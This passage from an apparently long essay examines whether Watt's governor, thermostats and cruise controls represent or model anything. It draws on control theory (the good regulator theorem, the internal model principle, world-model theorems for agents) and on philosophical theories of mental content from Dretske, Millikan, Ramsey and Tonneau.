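| 100 | 48° | 7.0 |
| 150 | 34° | 6.3 |

Tripling the load lowers the speed by less than a quarter, because in this example the speed varies with one over the square root of P + 100. As Weinberger admits, the textbook statement that the governor holds the speed constant is therefore roughly right in practice.

People who worked with such engines knew about the variation. A 1964 letter published by Farm Collector, which covers old farm machinery, explains that a governor of this kind has "no single exact speed" for one setting, but a band of speeds. An operator who wanted exactly the same speed as before under a new load had to adjust the setting by hand.

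In Weinberger's view, the governor matches steam to load by letting the speed vary. The bathtub likewise matches its outflow to its inflow by letting the depth vary. Holding the depth fixed by some outside means would break the match, and so would holding the engine's speed fixed. Weinberger does not deny that a nearly steady speed is useful in a mill, but thinks accounts of the governor have neglected the matching.

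This strengthens one part of the claim that the angle stands for the speed, because two things can be correlated only if both vary. If the engine's speed were constant, the mutual information between angle and speed would be zero, as it was for the radiation alarm when no leak ever happened. Engineers call a governor with only one equilibrium speed isochronous. CodeCogs explains that its balls could rest at any distance from the spindle at that speed, but that without friction they would fly to one extreme or the other at the slightest change. An observer could tell from their position whether the engine was too fast or too slow, but very little else. The ordinary governor's arms carry more information about the speed because the governor controls it less strictly.

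By the same analysis, the angle could also represent the load. In the table, 34° goes with a load of 150 N·m as reliably as with a speed of 6.3 rad/s, and the governor's job is arguably to match steam to load. The two correlations are equally reliable while the boiler is steady, but not if the fire burns low. If every valve opening yields only three quarters of its usual torque while the load stays at 100 N·m, the engine slows until the arms settle at about 39° and the spindle turns at about 6.5 rad/s. According to the formula for the resting angle, 39° is still correct for that speed. But anyone who used the earlier correlation to read the load from the angle would get about 133 N·m, which is a third too high. The angle depends directly on the speed, and on the load only through the speed, so its correlation with speed holds under more changes in conditions.

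This favours Bechtel's choice of what the angle represents, if it represents anything. It doesn't settle the question for someone who thinks content comes from function, since a part can have the function of responding to load even if it does so by responding to speed. Watt presumably wanted both a fairly steady engine and enough steam for the looms. There may be no definite answer to which of these the angle was "for", and how the governor works doesn't depend on the answer.

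The governor also contains no representation of a *target* speed that stays the same when the load changes. Weinberger says there is no such speed, so nothing in the machine could track how far the engine is from it. Textbook equations include a "desired" speed and angle, but he regards these as mathematical conveniences. A cruise control that adds up its error over time must track how far the car is from a set speed, and Weinberger leaves open whether it is better understood as representing its target. A similar dispute exists about the thermostat, which has a dial for setting the temperature.

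### Which disagreements are about the machine?

Weinberger and the textbooks disagree about how the machine behaves, which an engineer could settle by pressing a brake against the flywheel and recording the speed at which it steadies. Most of the dispute between van Gelder and Bechtel is about what it takes for one thing to stand in for another, and no further measurement would change either of their minds about that. They agree that the arms rise with the speed, lag behind it, and move the valve, which in turn affects the speed. Van Gelder thinks that a part so closely tied to what it measures does not stand in for it, and Bechtel thinks that it does.

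Whether the arms were put there to register the speed is a factual question about Watt's intentions and the history of engineering. We need a theory of representation to decide whether that history can give content to a piece of metal.

A disagreement about a word can still matter if people apply the word to brains. Eliasmith accepts van Gelder's conclusion about the governor but thinks the comparison with minds is too loose to support much. He also points out that van Gelder didn't stick to the comparison when he turned to thinking, and allowed that dynamical models could contain representations such as attractors, which are states that a system tends to settle into. The arms' 48° angle is itself an attractor when the spindle turns steadily at 7 rad/s. Eliasmith reasonably asks why the governor should be left out when so many kinds of state are allowed to represent.

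Keijzer objects to treating the question as settled, and argues that it is central to the shift from traditional cognitive science to approaches that stress the body and its surroundings. Isaac thinks these approaches have relied too heavily on intuitions about simple devices like Watt's governor. He prefers the example of the MONIAC, a computer from the late 1940s that models a national economy with water flowing between tanks. Its water moves as continuously as the governor's arms, and its tanks affect one another through the pipes. Yet it would be hard to explain what the machine was built to do without mentioning that the water levels stand for amounts of money.

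## Does a thermostat or cruise control contain a model?

The tanks and pipes of the MONIAC make its water levels affect one another much as sums of money do in an economy. Engineers who write about model-based control use "model" in a similar sense, for a set of signals inside a controller that relate to one another as certain quantities outside it do. A Smith predictor, which is a controller for processes that respond after a delay, contains an internal model in this strict sense. If it controlled a shower at the end of a long pipe, it would run a simulation of the shower, with one number for the water's temperature at the heater and another for its temperature at the shower head several seconds later. An engineer could find both numbers in the program. The controller could use the simulated temperature to adjust the heater before the real water arrived.

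Some people who work on control systems argue that an ordinary thermostat or cruise control contains no model, and that newcomers to the subject nearly always assume it does. A thermostat that switches the heating on at 20 degrees and off at 21 has no signal for the sun on the window or the power of the furnace. A simple cruise control multiplies the speed error by a constant, and has no signal for the slope, the wind or the weight of the passengers. The designer did need a model, because somebody had to know that the furnace warms the room, that it is powerful enough, and how the engine responds to the throttle. But the designer puts only the resulting rule into the device.

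The thermostat's rule contains very little, and nothing in the device detects when its sensor is warmer than the room. Suppose it is 10 degrees outside and a candle keeps the thermostat 5 degrees warmer than the rest of the room. The thermostat still switches when its sensor reads 20 and 21 degrees, so the room stays at 15 to 16. Similarly, if the brake-pedal switch that should disengage a cruise control fails, the controller opens the throttle further as the driver brakes.

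Some simple machines contain a model even under the strict definition. One simulated six-legged robot walks over hills using 44 proportional controllers, and onlookers tend to think it plans its route. It has no signal for the shape of the ground ahead, but it calculates where its feet are from its joint angles and limb lengths, so it has a limited model of itself.

### Replies to the strict view

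One reply is that a controller has a model of its environment if and only if there is mutual information between the two. The bend of a thermostat's metal strip carries information about the room's temperature, so the thermostat has a model. Like the correlational reading of "represents", this definition also covers puddles and warm bonnets. Defenders of the strict view allow that the strip can be called a one-variable model. But a thermometer may have the same strip, and it doesn't control anything. The setting inside the thermostat could also be called a model of the dial's position, and the current to the relay a model of the relay's state. These one-variable models still leave out what the device does. The rule "on below 20, off above 21" explains how the room stays warm, and it doesn't correspond to anything outside the thermostat. The strict view seems right about this explanation,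 even if the strip is a model in the broader sense.

Another reply is that the model is implicit. Closing the contact when the room is cold only makes sense if the furnace heats the room, so the design embodies that fact. On this view, a system has an implicit model if it behaves just as a system that used the model would. The idea can help with repairs. If a thermostat is wired to an air conditioner by mistake, a technician can look for the fault by asking which of the design's assumptions is false. Defenders of the strict view answer that "implicit" here just means "absent", and that by this reasoning a hammer would be a model of a nail. I would put it less strongly and say that the technician has learned something true about how the thermostat fits its surroundings, but hasn't found another part inside it.

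The most technical reply concerns linear controllers, whose output is a weighted sum of their signals. In one standard family of problems, the controlled system also responds linearly, the disturbances are normally distributed, and controllers are scored by an average of squared errors and squared effort, where lower is better. No controller can beat the best linear one on these problems, including a Bayesian controller, which keeps a probability for every possible state of the system, updates the probabilities after each measurement, and chooses the action with the lowest expected score. The two controllers give identical outputs. Someone who knows the measurement and the reference value can also calculate the Bayesian controller's probabilities from the linear controller's state, and vice versa. So the linear controller arguably does whatever information processing the Bayesian one does.

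The equivalence holds, but it doesn't settle what is inside a given device. The same linear controller can be the best one for several different problems. To work out the assumptions about the wind that are implicit in it, you first have to stipulate those about the driver's settings and the costs, as supporters of this reply accept. Identical outputs don't guarantee similar parts either, since a printed multiplication table gives the same answers as a calculator. For many of these problems, though, the best linear controller includes a Kalman filter, which runs a simulated copy of the system and corrects it after each measurement. Unlike a bare proportional controller, that controller contains a model even in the strict sense.

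Both sides expect the same behaviour from a thermostat, but they differ over what to expect inside an unfamiliar device. The strict view is more useful in practice there because it discourages the assumption that anything with complicated and apparently purposeful behaviour must contain a simulation.

### A cruise control on a slope

A cruise control with an integral term, which keeps growing while the error lasts, is a harder case than the thermostat. Let p be the car's speed, o the controller's output, and d the push on the car from slope and wind. In a simple description, the speed changes according to

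dp/dt = k·o + d

where k is how strongly the car responds to the controller. A proportional controller sets o = c(r − p), where r is the reference value and c is the gain. Take r = 100 km/h, k = 1 and c = 4, and let d be a steady 2, so that the push alone would add 2 km/h every second. A downhill slope of about 6% would do that. The speed stops changing when

4(100 − p) + 2 = 0

which gives p = 100.5. The car settles half a kilometre per hour too fast. A gain of 8 would halve the offset, but no finite gain removes it.

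Now add an integral term, i:

o = 4(100 − p) + i, with di/dt = 4(100 − p)

The term i stops changing only when the speed is exactly 100. At that point the proportional part is zero, so i has to cancel the push by itself, and it settles at −2. If the slope begins at time zero, the equations give these values:

| Seconds | Speed, proportional only | Speed with integral term | Integral term |
|---|---|---|---|
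| 0 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100.43 | 100.37 | −0.53 |
| 1 | 100.49 | 100.27 | −1.19 |
| 2 | 100.50 | 100.07 | −1.82 |
| 3 | 100.50 | 100.01 | −1.97 |

(A real car would respond more slowly.) The integral term settles at −d/k, the correction that the car needs, where d is the total push from slope and wind and k is the strength of the engine's response. A tailwind of the right strength on a flat road would also bring the term to −2, as would a gentler slope with a gentler wind, and the controller would respond in the same way. The total push is therefore a better candidate for what the term represents than the slope or the wind alone. But the term also depends on the engine. If the engine responded half as strongly, with k = 0.5, the same push would bring the term to −4.

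The proportional controller's output also settles at −2, since 4 × (100 − 100.5) = −2. Any controller that holds the speed steady on this slope must produce that output. Unlike the proportional controller's output, the integral term keeps its value when the error is zero, so it works as a kind of memory. When the road levels out, the term stays near −2 for a moment, and the car slows to below 100. As with the lag of the governor's arms, the equations don't determine whether the term briefly misrepresents the push or just takes time to change.

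### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, offered a proof that anything that controls well must have a model in some sense, even if these devices have none in the strict sense. They thought the proof would establish model-making as a necessity rather than an option, for designers and for the brain.

Their set-up has a system whose events S vary at random, a regulator that produces events R, and an outcome Z that depends on both. Regulation is successful when the entropy of Z is as low as possible, so that the outcome varies as little as it can. Suppose that three kinds of weather are equally likely and that a heater has three settings, with these results for the temperature of a room:

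| Weather | High | Low | Off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing | 20° | 15° | 10° |
| Cool | 25° | 20° | 15° |
| Mild | 30° | 25° | 20° |

The proof then goes as follows:

1. A regulator is a set of probabilities for each action, given the state of the system. Suppose ours picks "low" in cool weather and "off" in mild weather, but in freezing weather it tosses a coin between "high" and "low". The room is at 20° five times in six and at 15° one time in six, and the entropy is 0.65 bits.
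2. Moving probability from a rarer outcome to a commoner one always lowers the entropy. If the regulator always picks "high" in freezing weather, the room is always at 20° and the entropy is zero.
3. So if a regulator has the lowest possible entropy, all the actions that it might take in a given state of the system must lead to the same outcome. Otherwise, somebody could improve it as in step 2.
4. If several actions lead to that outcome, the regulator can always use the same one without changing the entropy. This leaves a rule that assigns exactly one action to each state of the system, R = h(S).

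Conant and Ashby call this kind of regulator the simplest optimal one. They call it a model because its actions are the system's events "seen through a mapping h". In the example, you could work out the weather from the heater's setting.

That is a very weak sense of "model". If a cellar stays at 12° in all weathers with the heater off, then leaving the heater off is an optimal rule. The rule assigns an action to each kind of weather, so it passes the test, but the heater's setting carries no information about the weather. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* makes this objection and concludes that the theorem is a neat result about entropy but has little to do with models. It also relays an example of a thermostat that reliably brings a room to 350°F, which counts as "good" regulation because the entropy is low.

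Conant and Ashby admitted that an optimal regulator need not be a model, though they called one that isn't unnecessarily complex. They also saw that adjusting the definition of a model could make almost any claim about models true. They were mainly interested in regulators that detect the cause of a disturbance before it does any harm. For example, a temperature recorder in a cow's brain shows no initial cooling of the blood when ice-cold air blows past the animal, because nerves in the skin have already set off the response. Thermostats and cruise controls act on errors, which Conant and Ashby considered a primitive method that can never bring the entropy to zero. They still held that the theorem covers such devices, but with a weaker kind of modelling.

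In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth writes that the theorem's original paper might have the most misleading title and summary of any mathematics paper he has seen. His reason is that people who make a model usually reconstruct the system's variables, which the theorem doesn't require. His repair adds an information bottleneck, a limit on how much the regulator can pass on from its observations. He argues that, under fairly general conditions, the best and smallest regulator must then build an internal model. A thermostat's rule uses only the latest temperature and the position of its own switch, so it is hard to see how the repair would apply to it.

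Others find the broad sense of "model" worth keeping. Beebe (2020), in *Knowledge Transfer in Cognitive Systems Theory*, argues that control depends on an effective match between the structures of a model and its target, and that artificial neural networks are error-controlled regulators that learn such a match through feedback. On this view, a single word is useful for what thermostats, networks and scientists have in common, even if the representation involved is minimal. But the theorem can't show that any particular network has more than this minimal representation.

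### The internal model principle

Control theory has a stricter result, the internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham published for linear systems in 1976. Under certain conditions, a controller that completely cancels a class of disturbances must contain a copy of the process that generates them.

The cruise control is a simple case because a steady push has very simple dynamics. It stays constant, and so does the integral term when there is no error, which is how the term can keep cancelling the push. If the road instead gets steadily steeper, so that the push grows by 0.4 every second, the integral term has to fall by 0.4 every second to keep up. It only falls while the car is too fast, so the car settles at 100.1 km/h. A second integral term, fed by the first, would remove this offset, because the controller could then produce a steadily growing correction without an error. To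 cancel the push from evenly spaced hills, the controller would need a part that oscillates at the same rate as the hills go by. An oscillator needs two quantities that drive each other, and these would be related in the same way as the push and its rate of change. With that part added, the cruise control would arguably have an internal model in the strict sense too.

Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, set out the assumptions behind a later and more abstract version of the principle:

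- The environment runs by itself, and neither the controller nor the thing it controls can affect it.
- Wherever the whole system starts, it ends up in its target states and remains there.
- Once it is there, the controller runs without needing any input.
- Each state of the environment then goes with exactly one state of the whole system.

"Model" here means a translation from the environment's states to the controller's states that preserves how they change. Letting the environment take one step and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then letting the controller take one step. For the cruise control, the translation turns a push of 2 into an integral term of −2, and both stay constant.

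The principle therefore distinguishes between devices that the good regulator theorem treats alike. A proportional controller doesn't reach its target on a slope, so the principle doesn't apply to it. A thermostat keeps the room within a band, but only by continuing to react to the room, which breaks the third assumption. The integral controller meets all four assumptions if we ignore the tiny error that remains as it settles.

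Baltieri and colleagues find the fourth assumption hard to justify. Without it, they can still prove that the controller models the whole system, which includes the environment, the controlled process and the controller itself. They add that the translation is part of a designer's or theorist's description of the system, not a mechanism inside the controller. The name "internal model" is therefore slightly misleading, because the integral term is inside the cruise control but is a model only through its relation to things outside, which someone has to work out.

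### A model that an observer supplies

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same four researchers, proves a theorem that covers every good regulator, including thermostats. It assumes that time passes in steps and that nothing happens at random. An observer chooses which conditions are good, such as a room between 19 and 25 degrees. A joint state combines a state of the device with a state of its surroundings. The device is a good regulator if there is some set of good joint states that the system never leaves once it is inside.

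For each state of the device, the observer can then list the states of the surroundings that go with it in this collection. Suppose the room with a certain thermostat is always between 19 and 21 degrees when the contact is closed, and between 20 and 22 when it is open. The observer treats these ranges as what the thermostat "believes". The theorem is that such beliefs always change consistently. When the device acts and gets a new sensor reading, the beliefs change as they would for a person who rules out whatever the reading excludes and may also forget some details.

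Every good regulator therefore has a model in the sense that an observer can interpret it as having one. Even a doorstop has a model in this sense. It has only one state, so the belief attributed to it never changes, and Virgo and colleagues call its model trivial. Their example at the other extreme is a detective whose knowledge of a case changes with each clue. They don't give a measure of where a device falls between these extremes. Such a measure would be useful for a thermostat, whose attributed belief changes, but only between two ranges.

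In their account, the observer decides what counts as the agent and what its goal is, and a different observer may attribute different beliefs to the same device. But whether an interpretation fits is a fact about how the device behaves. Unlike Conant and Ashby, they don't conclude that designers should start by building a model.

### Agents with many goals

A stronger result applies to machines that, unlike a thermostat, can pursue many goals. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model as an estimate of the probabilities of what follows each action. It proves that anyone who can give a sufficiently capable agent goals and watch what it does can calculate such an estimate. The proof assumes that the agent observes the complete state of its environment and chooses its actions without randomness. It also assumes that the environment has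 finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities never change.

Suppose that pushing a stiff door opens it with probability 0.7. An investigator who doesn't know this gives the agent a choice. It can press button A, and then it succeeds if the door opens at most 50 times in the next 100 pushes, or it can press button B and succeed if the door opens more than 50 times. A capable agent presses B. If the investigator repeats the question with 90 in place of 50, it presses A. The number at which the agent switches is close to 70, and this gives away the probability. If P is the true probability, n is the greatest number of steps in the goals that the agent can handle, and δ is the largest fraction by which it falls short of the best possible success rate, then the error in the estimate is at most

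√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

With P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, that is about 0.07 for n = 101 and about 0.02 for n = 1,001. Agents that can carry out longer plans must have more accurate information about their environment.

Richens and colleagues also tried a version of the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the average error still shrank as they learned to handle longer goals. But they proved that nobody can recover any of the probabilities from the choices of an agent that cares only about the next step, even if those choices are optimal. A thermostat can't take goals of this kind at all, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

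"Model" in this theorem means information that someone can extract from the agent's choices. The result holds for any internal design, even, in principle, a huge lookup table of goals and actions. Richens and colleagues say they haven't shown that the agent uses the model to plan, or anything deeper about what it knows. Still, the agent's choices must provide much more information than a constant rule could, because the estimate extracted from them has to match the real environment.

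Santiago Cifuentes of Dovetail Research removes two of the assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026). His theorem allows agents that act at random and that see only part of their surroundings, provided that δ is less than one half. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, which Cifuentes admits is counterintuitive. He explains that the goals in the proof are about the real states, whether or not the agent can see them, and that there is no time limit. After the first choice, the agent can do as well as possible by wandering at random until the required events happen, so it only needs to calculate which option is more likely to succeed. The theorem might be false if slowness were penalised, and it would be false if the goals concerned only what the agent observes. An agent could therefore have a "world model"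 in this sense without being able to tell which state it is in.

In current AI research the term is looser still. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that people apply it to anything from a predictor of how an environment will change to a learned simulator or a system that generates future observations and actions together. Whether a thermostat or cruise control contains a model therefore depends on which definition the speaker has in mind:

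| What "model" means | Thermostat | Cruise control with an integral term |
|---|---|---|
| Several signals that relate to one another as outside quantities do | No | No, unless it has extra parts, such as an oscillator |
| Mutual information with the environment | Yes | Yes |
| A rule that gives one action for each state of the system (Conant and Ashby) | Not quite: between 20 and 21 degrees, the contact's position also depends on whether the room was last too warm or too cold | Yes, once the speed has settled |
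| A translation that preserves how the environment changes (internal model principle) | The principle doesn't apply | Yes, for steady pushes |
| Beliefs that an observer can consistently attribute (Virgo and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, if it keeps the speed within the chosen range |
| Probabilities that someone can recover from its choices among many goals (Richens and colleagues) | The theorem doesn't apply | The theorem doesn't apply |

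## What would make an inner state literally a representation?

In the stricter sense, a representation can be wrong about what it stands for, so theories of representation have to allow for mistakes. Suppose that a pattern of activity has occurred in Jones's brain only when Jones saw a horse. One dark night Jones sees a cow, the same pattern occurs, and Jones says "There is a horse." Most people would say that the pattern means "horse" and that Jones has made a mistake. But if a state means whatever causes it, the pattern means "horse or cow on a dark night", and it was correct because there was a cow on a dark night. The example comes from *Representation and Normativity*, a set of university lecture notes that credits the problem to the philosopher Jerry Fodor.

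Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. A disjunction is a claim of the form "A or B", and each apparent mistake would add another "or" to what the state means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal theories lists other unwanted causes of a "dog" state, including a dose of LSD, electrodes in the brain, and the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?"

Measuring the correlation more carefully makes this problem worse. Suppose that out of 100 occurrences of Jones's pattern, a horse causes 90, a cow at night causes 9, and a fever causes 1. Given the pattern, the probability of a horse is 0.90, that of a horse or a cow at night is 0.99, and that of a horse, a cow at night or a fever is 1. Adding a cause to the list can never lower the probability, so a theory that defines content by the most reliable correlation will give the pattern a content that is never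 false. The oil lamp has the same problem. When it is lit, low pressure is only 66% likely, but it is certain that either the pressure is low or the lamp has given a false alarm.

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, adds two more difficulties. A brain state usually correlates best with other brain states, although the animal has to deal with the outside world. An animal may also rely on a weak correlation when its life is at stake, for example when a rustle makes a predator only slightly more likely.

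Counting only the causes that operate under normal conditions excludes some of the wrong causes, but not all of them. In good light and at a reasonable distance, cows don't set off Jones's "horse" state, but images of horses on the retina still do, and so does a question about which animal pulls a carriage. Fodor also objected that even if the state means "horse" in good light, this doesn't explain why it should still mean "horse" in the dark, where horses and cows both cause it. His own proposal was that cows set off the state only because horses do. If horses stopped having this effect, cows would stop too, but not the other way round. Philosophers have not agreed on this solution or any other.

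### What a state is supposed to indicate

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske used the idea of a function to explain how a state can misrepresent. He kept his earlier requirement that indication be certain under fixed channel conditions, so a state can't indicate something false. But a part can have a function that it fails to perform. For example, a damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin (*Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2004). Dretske therefore said that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, and misrepresents when it fails to perform that function.

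Dretske thought that learning can create such functions. A pigeon might have an internal state, C, that occurs when a green lamp is on. At first C has no particular effect on the pigeon's behaviour. A trainer then gives the pigeon grain for pecking while the lamp is green, and after enough rewards C causes pecking. C does so *because* it indicated the green lamp, since otherwise the pecking would not have been rewarded. From then on, C has the function of indicating green, and if an odd reflection sets it off, it misrepresents. In Stich's summary of Dretske's account, a representation that helps to shape behaviour in this way is a belief, "or at least a proto-belief".

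An oil-pressure warning light can misrepresent the pressure because its designers gave it a function, but its content then depends on what they intended. A theory of where content originally comes from can't start with functions that designers assign, so Dretske and others turned to learning and natural selection as sources of function.

But Dretske saw that functions can be indefinite. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that point them towards magnetic north, which leads them down into sediment without oxygen, where they thrive. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria swim up and die. This seems to be a case of misrepresentation if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free water, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field.

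In 1986 Dretske suggested that only creatures that can learn new ways of detecting the same thing have states with definite contents. A creature that could learn to find oxygen-free water by light, by taste, and by any number of other signs would have a state that correlated with the water itself rather than with any fixed list of signs. But this seems to imply that innate senses can never be in error, and Dretske later appears to have dropped the general requirement. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argued that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails, but that parts of the failure suggest a better theory.

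### What a state is used for

Ruth Millikan's account, first set out in 1984, gives more weight to how a state is used. In her view, every representation passes from a producer to a consumer, and natural selection or learning has fitted the two to each other. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and nearby beavers dive for cover. The beaver that slaps is the producer, and the ones that dive are the consumers. On this account, the slap represents danger at that place and time because there had to be such danger for diving to help earlier beavers survive.

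In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau (2016) defines a representation as a state whose biological function is to guide behaviour in ways that suit certain conditions, and counts it as true if those conditions hold. In an animal, the producer of such a state might be the visual system, and its consumer a system that controls movement.

Dretske and Millikan disagree about whether a representation must ever have been reliable. Suppose that diving uses one unit of a beaver's energy, and that staying on the surface when a predator is near does as much harm as losing 500 units. Diving at every slap is then better than ignoring slaps as long as there is danger more than once in 500 slaps. If there is danger once in 50, natural selection will favour beavers that dive. On Millikan's account, the slap still means danger, and it is false 49 times out of 50. On Dretske's account, it is hard to see how the slap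 could ever have indicated danger, unless we treat 49 cases out of 50 as breakdowns in the channel conditions.

Millikan's view fits warning signals better, including the oil lamp, which often gives false alarms. Her theory requires an evolved signal to have succeeded some of the time in the past. The radiation alarm in her example is never exposed to a leak, but it needs no past successes because engineers gave it its function.

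Millikan's account has its own trouble with indefinite functions. The usual example is a frog that snaps at anything small, dark and moving, which in a pond is usually an insect. Millikan holds that the frog's visual state means "frog food here", because snapping helped earlier frogs only when there was food. Karen Neander held that it means "something small, dark and moving here", because a frog's eyes and brain can't respond to nutritional value, so natural selection can't have favoured them for doing so. If the frog snaps at a lead pellet rolled past it, its visual state is wrong according to Millikan and right according to Neander. They can agree that a frog with a certain kind of brain damage is wrong when it snaps at the experimenter's hand. Some defenders of function-based theories accept that there is no single right answer for frogs, but argue that human thoughts are more definite.

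A second objection is that these theories make beliefs depend on history. Davidson imagined particles colliding by chance to form an exact copy of him, known as Swampman. Swampman talks about philosophy as Davidson did, and Davidson's friends can't tell the difference. But natural selection has not shaped Swampman and he has learned nothing, so on these theories his parts have no functions and he has no beliefs. Many people find that incredible. Millikan and Neander reply that the intuition is mistaken, just as people in 1700 could easily imagine water that was not H₂O, though such water was impossible. Papineau replies that his theory says what beliefs are in the actual world, so an imaginary exception doesn't refute it. Others define functions without history, for example as regular contributions to an organism's present goals. These definitions can allow Swampman to have beliefs, but they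 have met with objections of their own.

Tyler Burge objects that these theories imply that too many things have representations. On Millikan's version, arguably every living thing has them, including plants. Burge thinks a theory should attribute representations only where they help explain something psychological, and he doesn't think they do so for a bacterium. One way to make the theories stricter is to require a sense that can track an object's size, colour or shape as viewing conditions change.

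### Ramsey's job description

The philosopher William Ramsey made the question of explanation central in his book *Representation Reconsidered* (2007). He asked what a state has to do to be a representation at all, whereas much of the earlier debate was about what a given representation refers to. *Metaphor and Truth*, Tonneau's (2011) review of the book, quotes a comparison in which a biologist says that an organ contains a pump, but explains that the pump works by absorbing a chemical and does nothing else. The biologist has described a sponge, and calling it a pump is wrong as well as unhelpful, because a pump has to move material from one place to another.

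*Review of Representation Reconsidered* (Sprevak, 2011), a review of Ramsey's book, gives three requirements for a state to function as a representation: it must be capable of having content that doesn't depend on an interpreter, it must interact causally with other states, and its content must matter to how the system works or to the best explanation of how it works. The last requirement eliminates most candidates. If we can explain everything a state does without mentioning what it is about, then it is probably just a link in a causal chain.

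Ramsey uses this to argue that what he calls receptors, states that reliably respond to some condition, are not representations. The firing pin in a gun reliably moves when someone pulls the trigger, and the designers put it there for that reason. It seems to meet Dretske's conditions, yet nobody thinks it represents the trigger. If the pin strikes because someone has dropped the gun, we say the gun went off by accident, not that the pin misrepresented the trigger as pulled. Similarly, someone might plant a tree for its shade. The length of the shadow depends on the position of the sun, and the tree is there because of that, but the owner uses the shadow to keep cool, not to stand for anything.

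Neuroscientists say that a cell represents edges if it fires when an edge is in view. Ramsey thinks that calling the cell a causal link would explain its behaviour just as well. He suspects that neuroscientists have kept the word "representation" from an older theory. Grush (2008), in the review *Representation Reconsidered*, reports that Ramsey compares them to the early astronomers who put the sun at the centre of the planets but went on talking of celestial spheres.

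The older theory treats thinking as computation, and Ramsey accepts two of its uses of "representation", though he has some doubts about the first. A program might multiply 23 by 57 by calculating 23 × 50 = 1,150 and 23 × 7 = 161, then adding the results to get 1,311. To see the program's parts as multiplying and adding, we have to take the states that pass between them as standing for numbers.

The second use is for an internal structure that stands in for something outside, as a map does. Ramsey's example is a car that steers round an S-shaped course without sensors. Suppose the course is 100 metres long and the car contains a one-metre groove of the same shape. For every metre the car travels, a pin moves one centimetre along the groove, and the groove's direction at that point steers the car. The car stays on the course because the groove has the same shape. A driver with a map succeeds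 for the same kind of reason, so Ramsey counts the groove as a representation. If the groove's bends were reversed, the car would hit the barriers, and the mismatch would explain the crash.

The match in shape isn't enough by itself. Driftwood on a beach might happen to form a map to a nearby lake, but Ramsey says it represents nothing until somebody uses it as a map. Use also determines which thing a structure represents. A rat's inner map may have the same structure as many mazes, but it represents the one the rat is trying to get through.

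### Is there a real difference between receptors and stand-ins?

Sprevak finds Ramsey's argument against treating receptors as representations powerful, but doubts that matching structures are the right alternative. If two things match, each matches the other, but a map represents a town and the town doesn't represent the map. Matches are also too easy to find. Sprevak points out that the letters of his car's registration have the same structure as those of his dog's name. Requiring a match also excludes too much, since a crude map of Britain can represent the country even if its structure is wrong. Above all, a receptor can be a stand-in. In many theories of vision, the cells that respond to edges contribute to a larger model of the scene, and a person's success in dealing with real edges depends on that model. Ramsey's test might therefore admit many of the states he wanted to exclude.

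Philosophers often contrast maps, which have structure, with thermometers, which merely respond. Maley argues in *Structural Representation Is Analog Representation* that both belong to a single kind. In a thermometer, a greater height stands for a higher temperature, so the order of the heights matches the order of the temperatures. In a map, distances on paper match distances on the ground in the same way, but in more dimensions. By this definition the governor's arms also have the right structure, since higher speeds go with wider angles. Maley deliberately leaves open what makes any of these a representation. If he is right about the structure, the difference between the governor and a map must come from how each is used.

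Gładziejewski (2015), in *Explaining Cognitive Phenomena with Internal Representations*, proposes that a mechanism counts as representational if one of its parts meets four conditions: it is structurally similar to the thing represented, guides action, can work while separated from that thing, and allows errors to be detected. Ramsey's car seems to meet the first three but not the fourth, because nothing in it could detect that it was off course.

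The shower controller from the discussion of models meets all four conditions if it has a sensor at the shower head. Its simulation matches the pipe, guides the heater, and predicts the water's temperature before the water arrives. The controller can then compare the predicted temperature with the measured one. Grush thinks that simulations of this kind, which are common in modern control theory, also pass Ramsey's test. They are a problem for Ramsey's wider argument too, because he links inner models to the older computational theory, and these controllers don't belong to it.

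### Tonneau's key

Tonneau thinks that Ramsey should have rejected the groove as well. Suppose you try a bunch of keys one by one until a door opens. You use the key that matches the lock, and you succeed because of the match, but the key doesn't represent the lock. The groove in Ramsey's car also brings success by matching something, so by the same reasoning it represents nothing.

Tonneau argues that both cases lack independent access to the thing represented. Nobody could use a thermometer to represent temperature without knowing something about temperature in another way, and people knew about hot and cold long before there were thermometers. Someone who reads a map already knows what distances and angles are. The car has no sensors and no access to the course apart from the groove. He applies this argument to brains too. If an animal can know about its surroundings only through inner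 states that match them, it has nothing to compare those states with and can't be using them as representations. He concludes that scientists should give up the idea of inner representation altogether.

The key is a good counterexample to the claim that a useful match is enough. The demand for independent access is harder to assess because it could mean two things. If it means independent *knowledge*, then anyone who thinks that knowing consists in having inner representations will say that Tonneau has assumed his conclusion. He thinks that people are aware of their surroundings directly, without inner copies. But he also describes the demand as a need for separate causal exposure to the thing represented. A robot vacuum cleaner that stores a floor plan, bumps into a chair and corrects the plan seems to have had such exposure. Tonneau could answer that the bump is only one more effect inside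 the robot, but he would then have to explain why a person who touches a chair is different, since the touch is also an effect inside the person.

### Tracking what is out of reach

Unlike a key, which works in direct contact with its lock, a map is most useful when the lake it shows is out of sight. In *On the Origin of Objects*, the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith treats this kind of separation as the beginning of representation. Drossbucket's *The middle distance* collects his examples, the first of which is an imaginary "super-sunflower". An ordinary sunflower, at least in popular belief, turns to follow the sun and stops when the sun goes behind a tree. The super-sunflower keeps turning at a quarter of a degree a minute. If a redwood hides the sun for 40 minutes, the flower turns another 10 degrees and is facing the sun when it reappears.

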